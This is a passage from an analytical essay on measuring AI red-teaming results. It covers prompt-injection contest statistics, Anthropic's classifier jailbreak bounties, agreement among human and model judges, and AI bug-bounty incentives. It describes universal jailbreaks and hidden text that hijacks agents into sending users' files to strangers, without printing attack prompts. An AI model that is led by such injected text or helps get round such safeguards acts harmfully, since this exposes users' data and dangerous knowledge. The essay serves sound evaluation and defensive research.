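Because of this clustering, the published margins of error are too narrow for most purposes. Dziemian and colleagues give the success rate against tool-using agents as 4.82 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 4.68 to 4.96. Treating every attempt as independent gives an interval about that wide. That width would be reasonable for predicting how the same people would do on another day, but another contest would draw different people. Resampling whole entrants instead of single attempts would give a wider, more realistic interval. The researchers warn that a few skilled participants have a disproportionate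 influence on the results.

### Estimating what nobody has found

Organisers want to know how many flaws remain. Two old methods give rough estimates based on how often different people find the same flaw, but organisers often discard this information.

The Good-Turing method estimates the chance that the next find will be of a new kind. If a bounty programme has received 200 valid reports, and 40 of them each describe a kind of flaw that appears in no other report, the next valid report has about a 40/200, or 20 percent, chance of describing a new kind. This is because a report picked at random from the 200 has a 20 percent chance of describing a kind of flaw that is missing from the other 199.

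The method assumes that the next report comes from the same mix of people, targets and incentives as the earlier ones. It estimates how often new kinds of flaw will turn up, but not how many remain or how serious they are. It also needs duplicate reports. If a programme pays only the first person to report a flaw, others who find it may not report it, so widely known flaws look rare and the estimate is too high.

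The biggest difficulty is deciding what counts as a kind, because the Arena data fit almost any definition. If a kind is an exact text used against one model in one scenario, then all 8,648 successes are unique, because the organisers had removed the repeats, and the next success is certain to be new. But Dziemian and colleagues used language models to sort the attempts by strategy, first into nearly 1,000 clusters and then into 27 broad strategies. Even the rarest of the 27 appeared in more than 1,000 attempts, so if each broad strategy is a kind, the chance of finding a new one is close to zero. A useful definition lies between these two, perhaps grouping flaws that a single repair would fix. Organisers should choose it before they look at the results.

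Capture-recapture estimates the total number of flaws in a system. Ecologists use it to count fish by marking and releasing a first catch, then checking how many marked fish turn up in a second. Suppose one team finds 30 flaws, another finds 20, and six appear on both lists. The second team found a fifth of the first team's flaws. If it also found a fifth of all the flaws, the total would be 100 (30 × 20 / 6). The teams have found 44 different flaws, so 56 would remain unfound.

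This calculation assumes that the teams worked separately, the system stayed the same, someone matched the two lists correctly, and every flaw was equally easy to find. When the two lists share few flaws, a small change in the overlap can change the estimate a lot. With four flaws in common instead of six, the estimate would be 150, and with nine it would be 67.

The least realistic of these assumptions is that all flaws are equally hard to find. *STAR* (2024), a paper on making red teaming more systematic, reports that testers tend to favour familiar or easily exploited weaknesses, and that rewards for easily identified harms can make this worse. Easy flaws increase the overlap between teams, which makes the search look more complete than it is. Suppose that four of the six shared flaws were so easy that any team would have found them. Without those four, the teams found 26 and 16 flaws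 with two in common, which implies 208 harder flaws. Adding the four easy ones back gives a total of 212, with 168 unfound instead of 56.

The estimate can also be too high when teams specialise. If one team works on privacy and the other on fraud, their findings will overlap very little, even if each has found nearly everything in its own field. Most testers seem to share habits more than they divide the work, so I expect underestimates to be more common.

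### When to stop

Successful attacks in the Arena grew almost in proportion to attempts until the contest closed on schedule, so it never reached the natural stopping point, when new successes become rare. The total of 8,648 therefore largely reflects how long people kept trying, and a contest twice as long would probably have produced about twice as many.

But reworded copies of old attacks can keep the line straight, so a straight line does not mean the supply of flaws is endless. For several models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen, the line steepened somewhere between 4,000 and 9,000 attempts. Dziemian and colleagues think entrants may have found an effective strategy at that point and then reused it. Stopping at 4,000 attempts per model would have made those models look safer than they were.

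The useful count for deciding when to stop is the number of different kinds of flaw found. If this is plotted against the number of successful attacks, the slope of the curve is roughly the Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next success reveals a new kind. At the Arena's average of 31 attempts per success, a 20 percent chance means about 160 attempts for each new kind of flaw, and a 1 percent chance means about 3,100. An organiser can compare that effort with the value of another find, although one severe flaw may matter more than all the rest. Even a flat curve would show only that these entrants had run out of ideas, and others might still find new kinds of flaw.

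### Anthropic's classifiers: the invited bounty

Anthropic has repeatedly had outsiders test one family of safeguards, so its results show how well the safeguards' success in one test predicts their success in the next. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe filters that read a model's inputs and outputs and block material that could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They worried most about universal jailbreaks, which work across many questions, because a novice attempting a long technical process would need reliable help with nearly every step.

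For the first test, Anthropic received 800 applications through the bounty company HackerOne and invited 405 people, of whom about 183 actively took part. They had two months to find one method that would get a guarded model to answer ten forbidden questions. An answer counted if it had at least half the detail of one from a model without safeguards. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 per report, described the system's design to participants, and for most of the programme let them revise a report once after feedback.

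Participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours on the task (90 percent confidence interval: 3,242 to 7,417) and filed 113 reports. None answered all ten questions. One report seemed to, but it had exploited a fault in how Anthropic had connected the filter. The company paid $95,000 in total, mostly for partial successes.

Sharma and colleagues concluded that the approach "effectively defends against universal jailbreaks", but acknowledged that their testers were only a subset of possible adversaries and that the prototype was impractical. The prototype refused about 44 percent of ordinary traffic, and a filter that blocks so much will naturally block many attacks. By the rule of three, finding no universal jailbreak in 4,720 hours is consistent with a rate of up to one per 1,600 hours of similar work.

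### The public challenge

Anthropic opened a later version to the public from 3 to 10 February 2025, with eight levels, each a question on chemical weapons. An automatic grader told participants at once whether an answer had passed. Anthropic offered no prize until the third day, when it announced $10,000 for the first person to pass all eight levels and $20,000 for the first to do so with a universal jailbreak. Anthropic's results page, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), reports that 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 chats. A chart on the page gives 339 as the number who passed the first level, so more people may have tried.

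For the first five days, nobody passed all eight levels. Over the next two days four entries did, one of them with a universal jailbreak. If the challenge had closed on the fifth day, Anthropic could have reported a second test that nobody had fully passed.

Finding one universal jailbreak in 3,700 hours of public testing is consistent with the bounty's result. At the highest rate compatible with that result, the probability of finding at least one universal jailbreak in 3,700 hours would be about 90 percent. The public result therefore doesn't show that the later version was weaker, or that the public was more skilled than the invited testers. The system, the questions and the feedback had all changed, and one success is too little data to separate their effects.

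Even the number of successes depends on the definition. HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* lists one entry with a universal jailbreak, one with a borderline case, and two that used several separate jailbreaks. A reader could fairly count one, two or four successes. Willison (2025), a software developer, had already objected that the bounty's all-or-nothing goal hid partial jailbreaks, which would still reveal worrying gaps. The objection has some force, since nine of the bounty reports answered more than six of the ten questions when answers needed only half the detail. When full detail was required, no report answered more than five, and Sharma and colleagues thought many of the high-scoring answers would have had little practical use.

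A trivial jailbreak also counts the same as a dangerous one. In 2026 Anthropic proposed a draft severity scale, from 0 to 4, for jailbreaks that unlock help with cyberattacks. Each level is several times more serious than the one below. A jailbreak that gives attackers nothing beyond their existing tools scores 0, however many tasks it works on. Developers and attackers may still disagree about whether an attack is a jailbreak at all. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that a hacker claimed to have jailbroken Claude Fable 5 shortly after its launch, and that Anthropic denied it was a real jailbreak.

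### The 2026 successor

Anthropic (2025) ran another invited bounty in May 2025, on an updated version of the filters, and raised the top reward to $25,000. At least some of the table's figures for the older system probably come from that programme, because in both cases the filters guarded Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The table below compares that system with three successors that Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested in the same general way in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. They call a flaw high-risk if one attack gets the model to answer more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model, and universal if it gets the model to answer all eight.

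| System | Attempts | High-risk flaws | Universal jailbreaks among them | High-risk flaws per 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older system | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 0.019 |
| One filter that reads both sides of the conversation | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 0.009 |
| Two-stage version | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 0.009 |
| Production system | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 0.005 |

The production system refused only 0.05 percent of ordinary traffic, so its result did not come from blocking a large share of all requests, as the prototype's might have. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on it. Anthropic emphasised in its summary that nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak.

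Finding no universal jailbreaks in 198,000 attempts on the new system is weaker evidence of improvement than it sounds. Testers had found four in 695,000 attempts on the older system. If the new system were no better, 198,000 attempts would still produce none about 32 percent of the time. The rule of three gives an upper limit of one per 66,000 attempts for the new system, which is higher than the rate of one per 174,000 that testers achieved against the old one.

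The high-risk flaws are somewhat more informative. At the older system's rate, testers would have found about 3.7 in 198,000 attempts, and one or none only about 12 percent of the time. An improvement is therefore likely, though far from proven. Testers found two, five and one flaws in the three newer systems, which is too few to rank them.

All these calculations assume independent attempts, so the real uncertainty is greater. Anthropic also changed the programme for the last two systems, replacing four of the eight questions, raising the top reward to $35,000 and cutting the rewards for attacks that answered fewer questions. The lower rewards might have reduced the number of high-risk reports without any change in the filters. But participants also received practice questions with marking guides, which should have made them more effective.

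The two-stage version is the clearest example of how a clean run can mislead. Bounty participants made 569,000 attempts on it without finding a universal jailbreak, which by the rule of three suggests a rate below one in 190,000 attempts. Cunningham and colleagues add in a footnote that expert testers outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks in that version, with substantial effort and automated tools. No one could have predicted this from the bounty's figures, because they covered only the participants and the methods they used.

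## How reliable contributed reports and judgments are

A success rate can be unreliable even when everyone involved is honest. An entrant can misread what a model did, a judge can mark a harmless answer as harmful, and an attack can work once and never again. Anyone who receives a report needs to know whether the event happened, counts as a harm, will happen again, and is new.

### Establishing what happened

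Complete records settle most disputes about what a model did. At the 2024 DEF CON exercise, the software logged every prompt and response, so contributors could not report the failures and omit the cases where the model behaved well. The judging panel also spot-checked the data behind the reports and, according to *To Err is AI*, found several reports whose arguments did not match the evidence.

A log doesn't show whether what the model wrote is true. Ganguli and colleagues found that some of the home addresses their crowdworkers had extracted were apparently made up. They could not easily check other details, such as social security numbers, and filtered them out of the public data as a precaution. They also did not know whether workers who asked for dangerous technical instructions could tell a working answer from a useless one. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts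 as Attack Success?*, noticed the same problem when they labelled responses themselves. A programmer can judge whether a piece of code would work, but may accept an invented claim about the history of an unfamiliar country.

### How far people agree about harm

Ganguli and colleagues had three reviewers re-rate 1,000 of the attacks they collected in 2022, and compared the reviewers' ratings with the attackers' own. They measured agreement with Fleiss's kappa, which is 0 when raters agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they agree completely. The correction for chance matters because most outputs are harmless. If two raters each mark 10 of 100 outputs as harmful at random, they will still agree on about 82. If they agree on 90, kappa is only (90 − 82) / (100 − 82), or 0.44.

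Agreement between raters, measured by kappa, was 0.32 when they rated attacks' success on a five-point scale and 0.49 when the researchers reduced the ratings to yes or no. Leaving out the attackers' own ratings raised it to 0.55, so attackers judged their work somewhat differently from the reviewers. The researchers chose not to define "harmful", which probably also lowered agreement.

Later studies with many more raters found less agreement. In *Whose View of Safety?*, Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) analysed 637 people's ratings of 1,000 images from a public contest in which entrants tried to get image generators to produce unsafe pictures. They found a reliability of 0.24 on a similar scale. They favoured images that had divided earlier raters, so agreement on a typical contest entry would probably be higher. But *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic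 Perspectives* (2025) also reports 0.24 for a set of chatbot conversations with 123 ratings each.

Experts do not necessarily agree any better. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists used a shared scoring guide to rate 360 AI responses to invented messages about mental health. Agreement ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, depending on which quality they were scoring, while researchers usually want at least 0.40. It was lowest for responses about suicide and self-harm, where mistakes matter most. Three people are too few to show how much psychiatrists disagree overall, but the result shows that expertise and a scoring guide do not always produce agreement.

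Labellers seem to judge more reliably when the question is narrower. For *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), labellers judged only whether a model had complied with a harmful request, not whether its instructions would have worked. The researchers reviewed 90 of the hired labellers' assignments and agreed with 95 percent of the verdicts, though that figure is not corrected for chance agreement. The drawback is that a model can comply fully and still produce nothing that would help a criminal. Wan and colleagues recommend that researchers state how much weight they give to compliance and to likely consequences.

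### Noise and real differences

Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, distinguish three reasons why raters disagree. Raters may misunderstand the task, the instructions may be vague, or people may hold different values. To tell these reasons apart, the researchers used 350 chatbot conversations that 123 people had rated to work out which features led each person to call a conversation unsafe.

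Some raters marked conversations as unsafe because the user was offensive, although their task was to judge only the model's reply. This is a plain error that better training would reduce. Others objected when the model changed the subject instead of challenging an offensive user. The instructions did not say whether changing the subject was acceptable, so the developer needs to decide and write a rule. Even then, raters may still disagree because their values differ. When a user insisted that the Earth was flat and the model kindly changed the subject, millennial raters were more likely than older ones to call the reply unsafe. Oesterling and colleagues acknowledge that disagreements caused by vague instructions can be hard to separate from those caused by differing values, because writing a clearer rule often means choosing whose values to follow.

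Having more people rate each item is a practical way to test whether disagreement is random, because random mistakes tend to cancel out while consistent differences remain. The psychiatrists' average scores differed by up to 1.69 points on a five-point scale, and in interviews they described coherent but incompatible approaches that prioritized safety, keeping the person engaged, or cultural context. Averaging their scores could produce a standard that none of them would use with a patient.

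Rastogi and colleagues divided the agreement within each group of raters by the group's agreement with everyone else. A ratio above 1 means that members agree with each other more than with outsiders. The ratio was about 1.4 for Black raters aged 18 to 27, but close to 1 for most groups. Differences in average ratings were also small. The probability that a Black rater gave a higher harm score than a white rater was 57 percent, where 50 percent would mean no difference.

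Small differences can still change verdicts. The researchers simulated panels of five raters. Of the 450 images in the bias category, panels of South Asian, Latino or Black raters would each flag 24 to 28 that panels of other raters would pass. Raters trained in safety policy also missed many bias cases that the larger and more varied group flagged. Nobody recorded the trained raters' backgrounds, so it is unclear whether their training or their backgrounds explain the difference.

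Demographic groups account for only part of the disagreement. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement* reports that demographics only weakly predicted ratings of the chatbot conversations. *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (2026) cites earlier findings that a person's moral values and rating habits predict safety labels better than broad demographics, though data on these values and habits is harder to collect. A contest that recruits one rater from each group may therefore still miss relevant views. Organisers should at least keep the individual ratings, because a majority vote gives the same verdict for a 3–2 split as for a unanimous panel.

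### Model judges

Large contests use language models as judges because people cannot read everything. Wan and colleagues ran eight automatic judges on the same 1,040 responses from two older Llama models under attack. A model's measured attack success rate ranged from 1.9 to 7.7 percent, depending on the judge. One of the researchers labelled the same responses by hand and found rates of 4.2 and 5.0 percent. The judges' agreement with those labels ranged from a kappa of 0.21 to 0.81. The best judge was a language model with written criteria and a yes-or-no question.

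Two judges disagreed about which model was easier to attack. OpenAI's moderation filter rated Llama 3 as clearly easier, partly because it counted refusals that mentioned bombs as harmful. Another judge leaned toward rating Llama 3 as harder to attack because it missed a lot of the model's misinformation. The hand labels showed little difference between the models. One person made those labels, so they may contain errors, but counting a refusal as a successful attack is clearly wrong.

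All eight judges agreed on 928 of the 1,040 responses, nearly all of them failures. They disagreed on the other 112, which included 39 of the 48 responses the researcher had labelled as successes. Judges can therefore agree on most responses and still disagree on most of the ones that determine the success rate.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* concentrates on such difficult cases. The researchers attacked four models and had people label only the responses that one automatic judge had called harmful. People agreed with that judge on 1,437 of 6,642 responses, or 22 percent. The researchers then tested four other judges on a selection with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, and these did only slightly better than chance on average. Judges may be more accurate on ordinary outputs, because the selection excluded the obvious refusals that they usually get right. Even so, someone should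 check a judge's positive verdicts before publishing a success rate.

When a judge mistakes harmless responses for harmful ones, attackers who make more attempts appear more successful than they are. If a judge makes this mistake on 1 percent of harmless responses, an attacker who submits 100 of them has a 63 percent chance of at least one false success. In one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, an automated attack that relied on many tries had the highest success rate before the researchers corrected for false positives, and the lowest afterwards.

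The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena of late 2025 also allowed unlimited attempts. If its judges had wrongly accepted 2 percent of failed submissions, about 1,200 of the 8,648 recorded successes would be false. The real number is probably lower, because in nearly all the scenarios an ordinary program also had to confirm that the forbidden action had happened. Contests that judge only text lack this check.

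Adding more model judges is not a reliable solution. *Do Encoders Suffice?* (2026) reports a kappa of about 0.23 among seven safety judges, with some pairs agreeing barely more often than they would by chance. The judges in *A Coin Flip for Safety* were sometimes nearly unanimous and still wrong. Performance also varies by subject, and *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) finds judges better at recognising violent content than unsafe financial advice.

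### Whether an attack works again

A language model's output is partly random, so the same attack can succeed on one try and fail on the next. The Arena's judges ruled on each submission once. When Dziemian and colleagues reran the benchmark attacks, many failed on the same model they had originally worked on. For the Claude and GPT families and some of the weaker models, at least half worked again.

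Some attacks were bound to fail when rerun because of how the contest selected them. If entrants try 100 different texts that each work 10 percent of the time, about ten will succeed and enter the collection of winning attacks, but only about one of those ten will succeed again on a rerun. The contest's 10 percent success rate is still correct, but it would be a mistake to conclude that the contest found ten dependable attacks.

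A single rerun also can't show whether a 50 percent rate means that half the attacks work every time or that all of them work half the time. Developers would want to know, since a few dependable attacks are easier to study and fix than many erratic ones. Running each attack ten times would largely answer the question.

Organisers could instead require every attack to work repeatedly before they accept it. At least one bounty programme requires success in half of all tries. Such a rule removes flukes, gives developers something they can reproduce, and discourages people from submitting every lucky result. If the test is at least five successes in ten tries, an attack that works 10 percent of the time will pass only about once in 600 tests. But an attack that works half the time will fail the test 38 percent of the time.

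More seriously, the rule excludes rare failures, which matter because an attacker can often try again for free. If an attack works one time in 20, someone who plants it in 45 emails has a 90 percent chance of at least one success. The same attack would almost never pass a test that requires five successes in ten tries. It would be better to ask contributors how many times they succeeded in a fixed number of tries, and to accept lower success rates for more severe harms.

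Organisers also need to decide what must be reproducible, such as the outcome or the method. *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess, 2025) describes a contest in which some teams solved the final challenge in a way the organisers had not intended. These solutions counted because the organisers graded the outcome, not the method.

### Whether a finding is new

Whether a report counts as new depends on what the organisers compare it with. The Arena removed only exact copies, so reworded attacks counted as new. Some crowdworkers in the 2022 study produced large numbers of attacks by changing a word or two in a template, which raised their earnings but taught the researchers little.

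At DEF CON in 2024, the most common reason for rejecting a report was that it gave one more example of a known type of failure. Contributors could hardly avoid this without knowing what others had found. *To Err is AI* recommends a public list of accepted reports, and eventually a database like the one the US government keeps for software vulnerabilities. The list would reduce duplicates, but it would also show attackers flaws that nobody has fixed yet.

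### The DEF CON 32 exercise

The August 2024 exercise at DEF CON 32 tried to address all these questions in two days. Participants tested OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI, together with a filter called WildGuard. They had to show that the system departed from its documentation, which the organisers had deliberately filled with claims the system could not meet. The 495 participants submitted 200 reports, and the organisers paid $7,400 of a $10,000 prize fund.

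A panel from the Allen Institute and the UL Research Institutes, its partner in OLMo's safety programme, ruled on the reports. It considered whether each problem was important, was supported by the evidence and contradicted the documentation. The Allen Institute was helping to judge complaints about its own model, although volunteers joined the discussions to represent the contributors.

The panel struggled because each report was a small scientific argument that needed its own "mini-peer review". The organisers had planned the event in three months and combined four existing pieces of software. Contributors had no report template and no tool for labelling outputs as safe or unsafe, so they had to describe their judgments in free text. The panel in effect ran a help desk. It also had to decide whether an answer was harmful when that depended on the user's purpose or on local law, and sometimes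 whether a chemical formula was dangerous. Specialists, including legal experts, were available, and the panel thought it coped partly because the hackers had similar backgrounds and submitted similar reports.

Most contributors were used to ordinary security work, in which one working break-in proves a vulnerability. They submitted single prompts that had produced a harmful answer, but one such example could not disprove the documentation's statistical claims. During the first day, the panel introduced a $50 reward for interesting single examples and kept the $500 reward for systematic failures. Contributors then began mass-producing jailbreaks to collect the $50, and the panel stopped paying for single jailbreaks by the end of the day.

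The small reward did encourage one security engineer, frustrated by early rejections, to keep going. After winning some of the $50 bounties, the engineer learned to demonstrate systematic failures and eventually earned $2,350, nearly a third of all the money paid out. *To Err is AI* concludes that organisers should recognise single examples but limit how many they reward.

The contributor who won the prize for best single submission went through a similar process, according to an account published by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. After earning a first bounty for a jailbreak, the winner was puzzled by the new rules and asked an organiser how a vulnerability differed from a flaw. The organiser said to attack the documentation instead of the model. The winner then reported eight prompts that got the model to give false legal information, with statistics on how often each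 worked. The panel replied that the report was promising but needed 20 prompts. The winner wrote 12 more, although the model was responding slowly by then. The panel also began to require reports in English, because it had trouble grading samples in languages such as Japanese and Korean.

Some of the flaws came from how the organisers set up the test. Other OLMo documentation, which contributors had not seen, already ruled out legal advice, so the winning report partly exposed a gap in the documentation written for the event. The panel also discovered that the filter was more permissive than expected. When the filter detected a harmful request, it prompted OLMo to refuse instead of blocking the answer itself, and many reports reflected that choice. *To Err is AI* therefore recommends that developers document the whole system that users interact with, including its filters.

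### Reporting a statistical flaw

A report that a model fails too often needs a claim to test, the number of failures and the total number of tries. Suppose the documented refusal rate is 95 percent and a contributor finds three failures in 20 prompts, a failure rate of 15 percent. A model that did refuse 95 percent of the time would still fail three or more of 20 prompts about 8 percent of the time. With 30 failures in 200 prompts, the failure rate is the same, but such a model would fail that often less than once in a million times.

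The choice of prompts can still mislead. The DEF CON winner asks whether a model that refuses only 90 percent of toxic questions about left-handed people needs new documentation. If a contributor tests 20 such groups separately, with a 5 percent chance of a false alarm for each, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64 percent when there is no real problem with any group. A complete log would include the other 19 tests. Ideally, the contributor would then retest the flagged group with new prompts.

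### What checking costs

Someone has to triage the reports by sorting them into valid, invalid and duplicate, then ranking the valid ones. Human judgment is expensive even when each decision is quick. Rastogi and colleagues paid raters $22.50 for about 50 images, which took 37 minutes on average, or about 45 cents and 44 seconds per rating. At that price, five ratings for each of the Arena's 67,634 submissions would have cost about $152,000, nearly four times the prize fund. Reading an agent's actions also takes longer than looking at an image.

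Checking a sample is much cheaper. At the same price, having five people rate 500 accepted and 500 rejected submissions would cost about $2,250, enough to roughly estimate how often the automatic judges err in each direction. The rejected submissions are needed to find successes the judges missed. *A Coin Flip for Safety* left them out to save money, so its labels can correct for false successes but not for missed ones.

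Reports that need expert review cannot be sampled in this way, because the purpose is to find the good ones. If a review takes half an hour and one report in ten is valid, each valid finding takes five hours of expert time. If submitting becomes easier and only one in 50 is valid, each takes 25 hours. Reports written by AI make this worse. Tired reviewers are also likely to make more mistakes, so many weak reports can lead to worse decisions about the strong ones.

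The DEF CON panel saved time by fully reviewing only the reports that had passed quicker checks. If a five-minute check removes 80 percent of 200 reports and a full review takes an hour, the panel would need about 57 hours instead of 200. But a quick check risks rejecting a report of an important flaw because the contributor explained it badly, as beginners often do. The panel reduced that risk by sending reports back with advice, which took up some of the time it had saved.

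Contributors can also make their evidence easier to check. The DEF CON winner began by trying to get the model to agree with common legal misconceptions, and had to read every answer closely to see whether the model had agreed. The winner then switched to asking about laws that did not exist. Any summary of such a law had to be false, so neither the winner nor the panel needed to look anything up.

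## Bug bounties, prizes and what pay draws out

A company that pays outsiders to report problems has to decide in advance which problems it will pay for and how much. Contributors tend to look for whatever earns money, so the price list influences what they find. Software companies have bought reports of security flaws since at least the early 2000s. AI companies have adopted this practice, but their public programmes mostly pay for problems that resemble software flaws.

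### From published scope to payment

A bug bounty begins with a published scope, which lists the products outsiders may test, the kinds of flaw that qualify and usually the payment for each level of severity. A contributor who finds a flaw reports it privately, with steps for reproducing it. Many companies use a platform such as HackerOne or Bugcrowd to receive reports and track each contributor's results. The company triages the report, decides how severe the flaw is, pays the contributor and repairs the product.

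The bug bounty for curl, a free data-transfer program used in phones, cars and televisions worldwide, illustrates the work involved in judging reports. From 2019 to 2024, its maintainers took a median of 36 hours to decide whether a report described a security flaw. They then had to settle the flaw's severity with the reporter, who usually rated it higher than they did. A low-severity flaw earned roughly $500, a medium one $2,500 and a high one almost $5,000.

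This works because software flaws usually have three properties. They break a rule the designers meant to enforce, such as the rule that one customer cannot read another's files. They reappear whenever someone recreates the same conditions, and a programmer can usually remove them by changing some code.

### Why AI behaviour fits badly

It is often unclear whether an AI's behaviour counts as a flaw. If a contributor gets a chatbot to explain how a common poison affects the body, that could be a safety failure or a good answer to a nursing student. A company can write a rule for this case, but it would need thousands of such rules, and contributors would still have to guess about cases the rules didn't cover.

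A model flaw also has no single patch. A developer can train the model to refuse the reported prompt, but a reworded version may still work, and the training may make the model refuse harmless requests. When OpenAI launched its security bounty in 2023, it asked people to report model safety issues through a separate form, saying they are "not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed", according to TechRadar's *OpenAI will give researchers up to 20k for finding security flaws*. The lack of a single patch also makes duplicates harder to recognise. Two differently worded prompts exploit the same flaw if one repair stops both, but the company may not know that until it has tried the repair.

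Because a model's output varies between runs, a company also has to decide how often an attack must work to earn a reward.

Companies have found two partial solutions. One is to pay for reports of harmful actions instead of harmful words. If hidden text makes an agent send a user's files to a stranger, the log records what happened, and nobody would dispute that it is a flaw. The other is to set a fixed list of forbidden questions for contributors to get answered. Anthropic's *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program* announced one for the 2024 classifiers bounty. Contributors knew what they had to achieve, and Anthropic did not have to decide what counted as harmful for each report.

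### The programmes on offer

The table lists the main programmes. The terms for Anthropic and Google come from *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a critical essay posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in June 2026. An NDA (non-disclosure agreement) is a contract that forbids participants from discussing the work.

| Programme | What it pays for | Who may enter | NDA | Top reward |
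|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Safety Bug Bounty | Harmful actions by agents, leaks of company information, evasion of account controls | Anyone | None listed | $7,500 |
| OpenAI Bio Bounty Program | A universal jailbreak that passes a fixed biology test | Accepted applicants | Required | $50,000 |
| OpenAI Security Bug Bounty | Conventional software flaws | Anyone | None listed | $100,000, or $172,000 with bonuses |
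| Anthropic's jailbreak bounty | A universal jailbreak that gets answers to fixed biology questions | Applicants or invitees with relevant experience | Required | $35,000 |
| Google's AI bounty | Harmful actions by AI products, leaks of user data, model theft | Anyone | None listed | $20,000 |

On 25 March, OpenAI (2026) launched the Safety Bug Bounty for reports of harms that do not count as security vulnerabilities. A report that an attacker's text can hijack an agent qualifies only if the attack works at least half the time. Reports of most other harmful actions by an agent must show plausible and material harm. OpenAI may also reward reports of flaws outside its list if the flaws lead directly to user harm and have "actionable, discrete remediation steps". SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks* adds that the $7,500 maximum is for severe, consistently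 reproducible problems reported with recommended fixes, and that all rewards are at OpenAI's discretion.

Asking contributors for discrete remedies again assumes that every flaw has a patch. A contributor might show that a chatbot gradually starts agreeing with a user's delusions, but could hardly specify the retraining that would stop it. Asking for remedies therefore probably adds little when the problem is a model's general behavior.

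OpenAI excludes jailbreaks from its public programme and handles the most dangerous ones privately. On 9 July, OpenAI (2026) made a temporary biology bounty permanent and raised the reward for a universal jailbreak from $25,000 to $50,000. People can apply at any time, giving their name, affiliation and experience. OpenAI may pay smaller amounts for partial successes but doesn't say how much. It has good reason for secrecy, since a working method might help someone make a weapon. However, outsiders cannot judge the safeguards from the bounty unless OpenAI publishes how many people tried and for how long, as Anthropic did for its classifiers bounty.

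Anthropic's top reward for a universal jailbreak has more than doubled since August 2024. In 2025 the company also opened a public form for reporting universal jailbreaks in its released models, but did not promise payment.

Google's bounty excludes made-up answers and jailbreaks that only produce forbidden content. Rewards depend on the importance of the product and the kind of harm, and are highest for harmful actions and leaks of sensitive data.

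Other developers offered less, at least until recently. In mid-2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risks, compared seven companies and listed a bounty for universal jailbreaks only at Anthropic. Meta limited its bounties to privacy and security, and DeepSeek, xAI and Zhipu had none.

OpenAI pays far more for conventional security flaws than for safety flaws. Pogorelec (2026), in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*, reports that in November the company more than quadrupled, on average, the midpoints of its reward ranges for medium, high and critical flaws. An ordinary critical flaw now earns up to $30,000 and an exceptional one up to $100,000, before bonuses for good reports and loyalty. The highest possible payment is about 23 times the top reward in the public safety programme. The gap may partly reflect the stakes, since one software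 flaw could expose every customer's account. But people who can look for either kind of flaw have a financial reason to choose security.

### Six rewards and a $250 average

The June 2026 essay criticises OpenAI's public safety programme for rewarding only six reports and paying an average of $250 over the previous three months. Since $250 is also the minimum, every reward in those months must have been exactly $250. A few days after the launch, Quinn counted two rewards averaging $500 in *OpenAI Launches AI Safety Bug Bounty*. If the other four were $250 each, the programme had paid about $2,000 in total. When Quinn wrote, OpenAI's security bounty had rewarded 417 flaws, with a recent average of $591, so typical payments in the two programmes differed much less than the maximums.

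The essay dates the programme to July 2025, but OpenAI announced it in March 2026. A private trial before the public launch might explain the difference. The start date affects how bad the figures look, because six rewards in eleven months is a much slower pace than six in three.

According to the essay, OpenAI's systems were most likely already fairly robust, but too few people may have known about the programme, or OpenAI may have been trying to keep payments low. The number of rewards cannot show which explanation is right without the number of reports. Six rewards from ten reports would suggest that hardly anyone took part, while six from 600 would suggest either very poor reports or very strict judging. The essay recommends that companies publish examples of accepted and rejected reports, which would take little effort and help people decide what to look for.

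The essay also calls the 50 percent repeatability rule far too strict and treats it as applying to the whole programme, but OpenAI's announcement applies it only to attacks that hijack a user's agent. The detailed rules, which the essay quotes, also accept "partial or probabilistic exploits if the result is still high impact", as long as the researcher shows that the result was not a fluke. The objection is still good for hijacked agents, because an attacker can put a text that rarely works in front of many agents.

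The essay also proposes public rewards for jailbreaks that produce dangerous information. OpenAI's rules exclude disallowed content because such cases are "complex and not addressable through traditional security fixes". A team that repairs software may be the wrong place to send these reports, but they may still be worth paying for, and OpenAI itself privately offers $50,000 for one kind. A stronger argument against public rewards is that they would attract a large number of reports that need expert review. The essay suggests using language models to grade them, but model judges make mistakes too. A better compromise might be a public version of the fixed exam, with experts checking only the answers that pass an automatic grader. Anthropic's public challenge in February 2025 was close to this.

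### What different prizes reward

The simplest way for a contest to pay for attacks is a fixed amount per success, which suits an organiser who wants many examples to train on. But it encourages people to repeat whatever worked, as the DEF CON organisers found when they offered $50 for single examples. The total cost also has no upper limit. At $50 each, the 62,000 successes in the 2025 Agent Red Teaming Challenge would have cost $3.1 million.

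A prize for the first success costs a known amount and encourages people to report quickly. Once someone wins, the other participants have little financial reason to continue, even if they would have found a different method that the developer needs to know about. Prizes for speed have a similar effect and also favour people who are free when the contest opens. Gray Swan reduces that advantage by releasing new targets each week.

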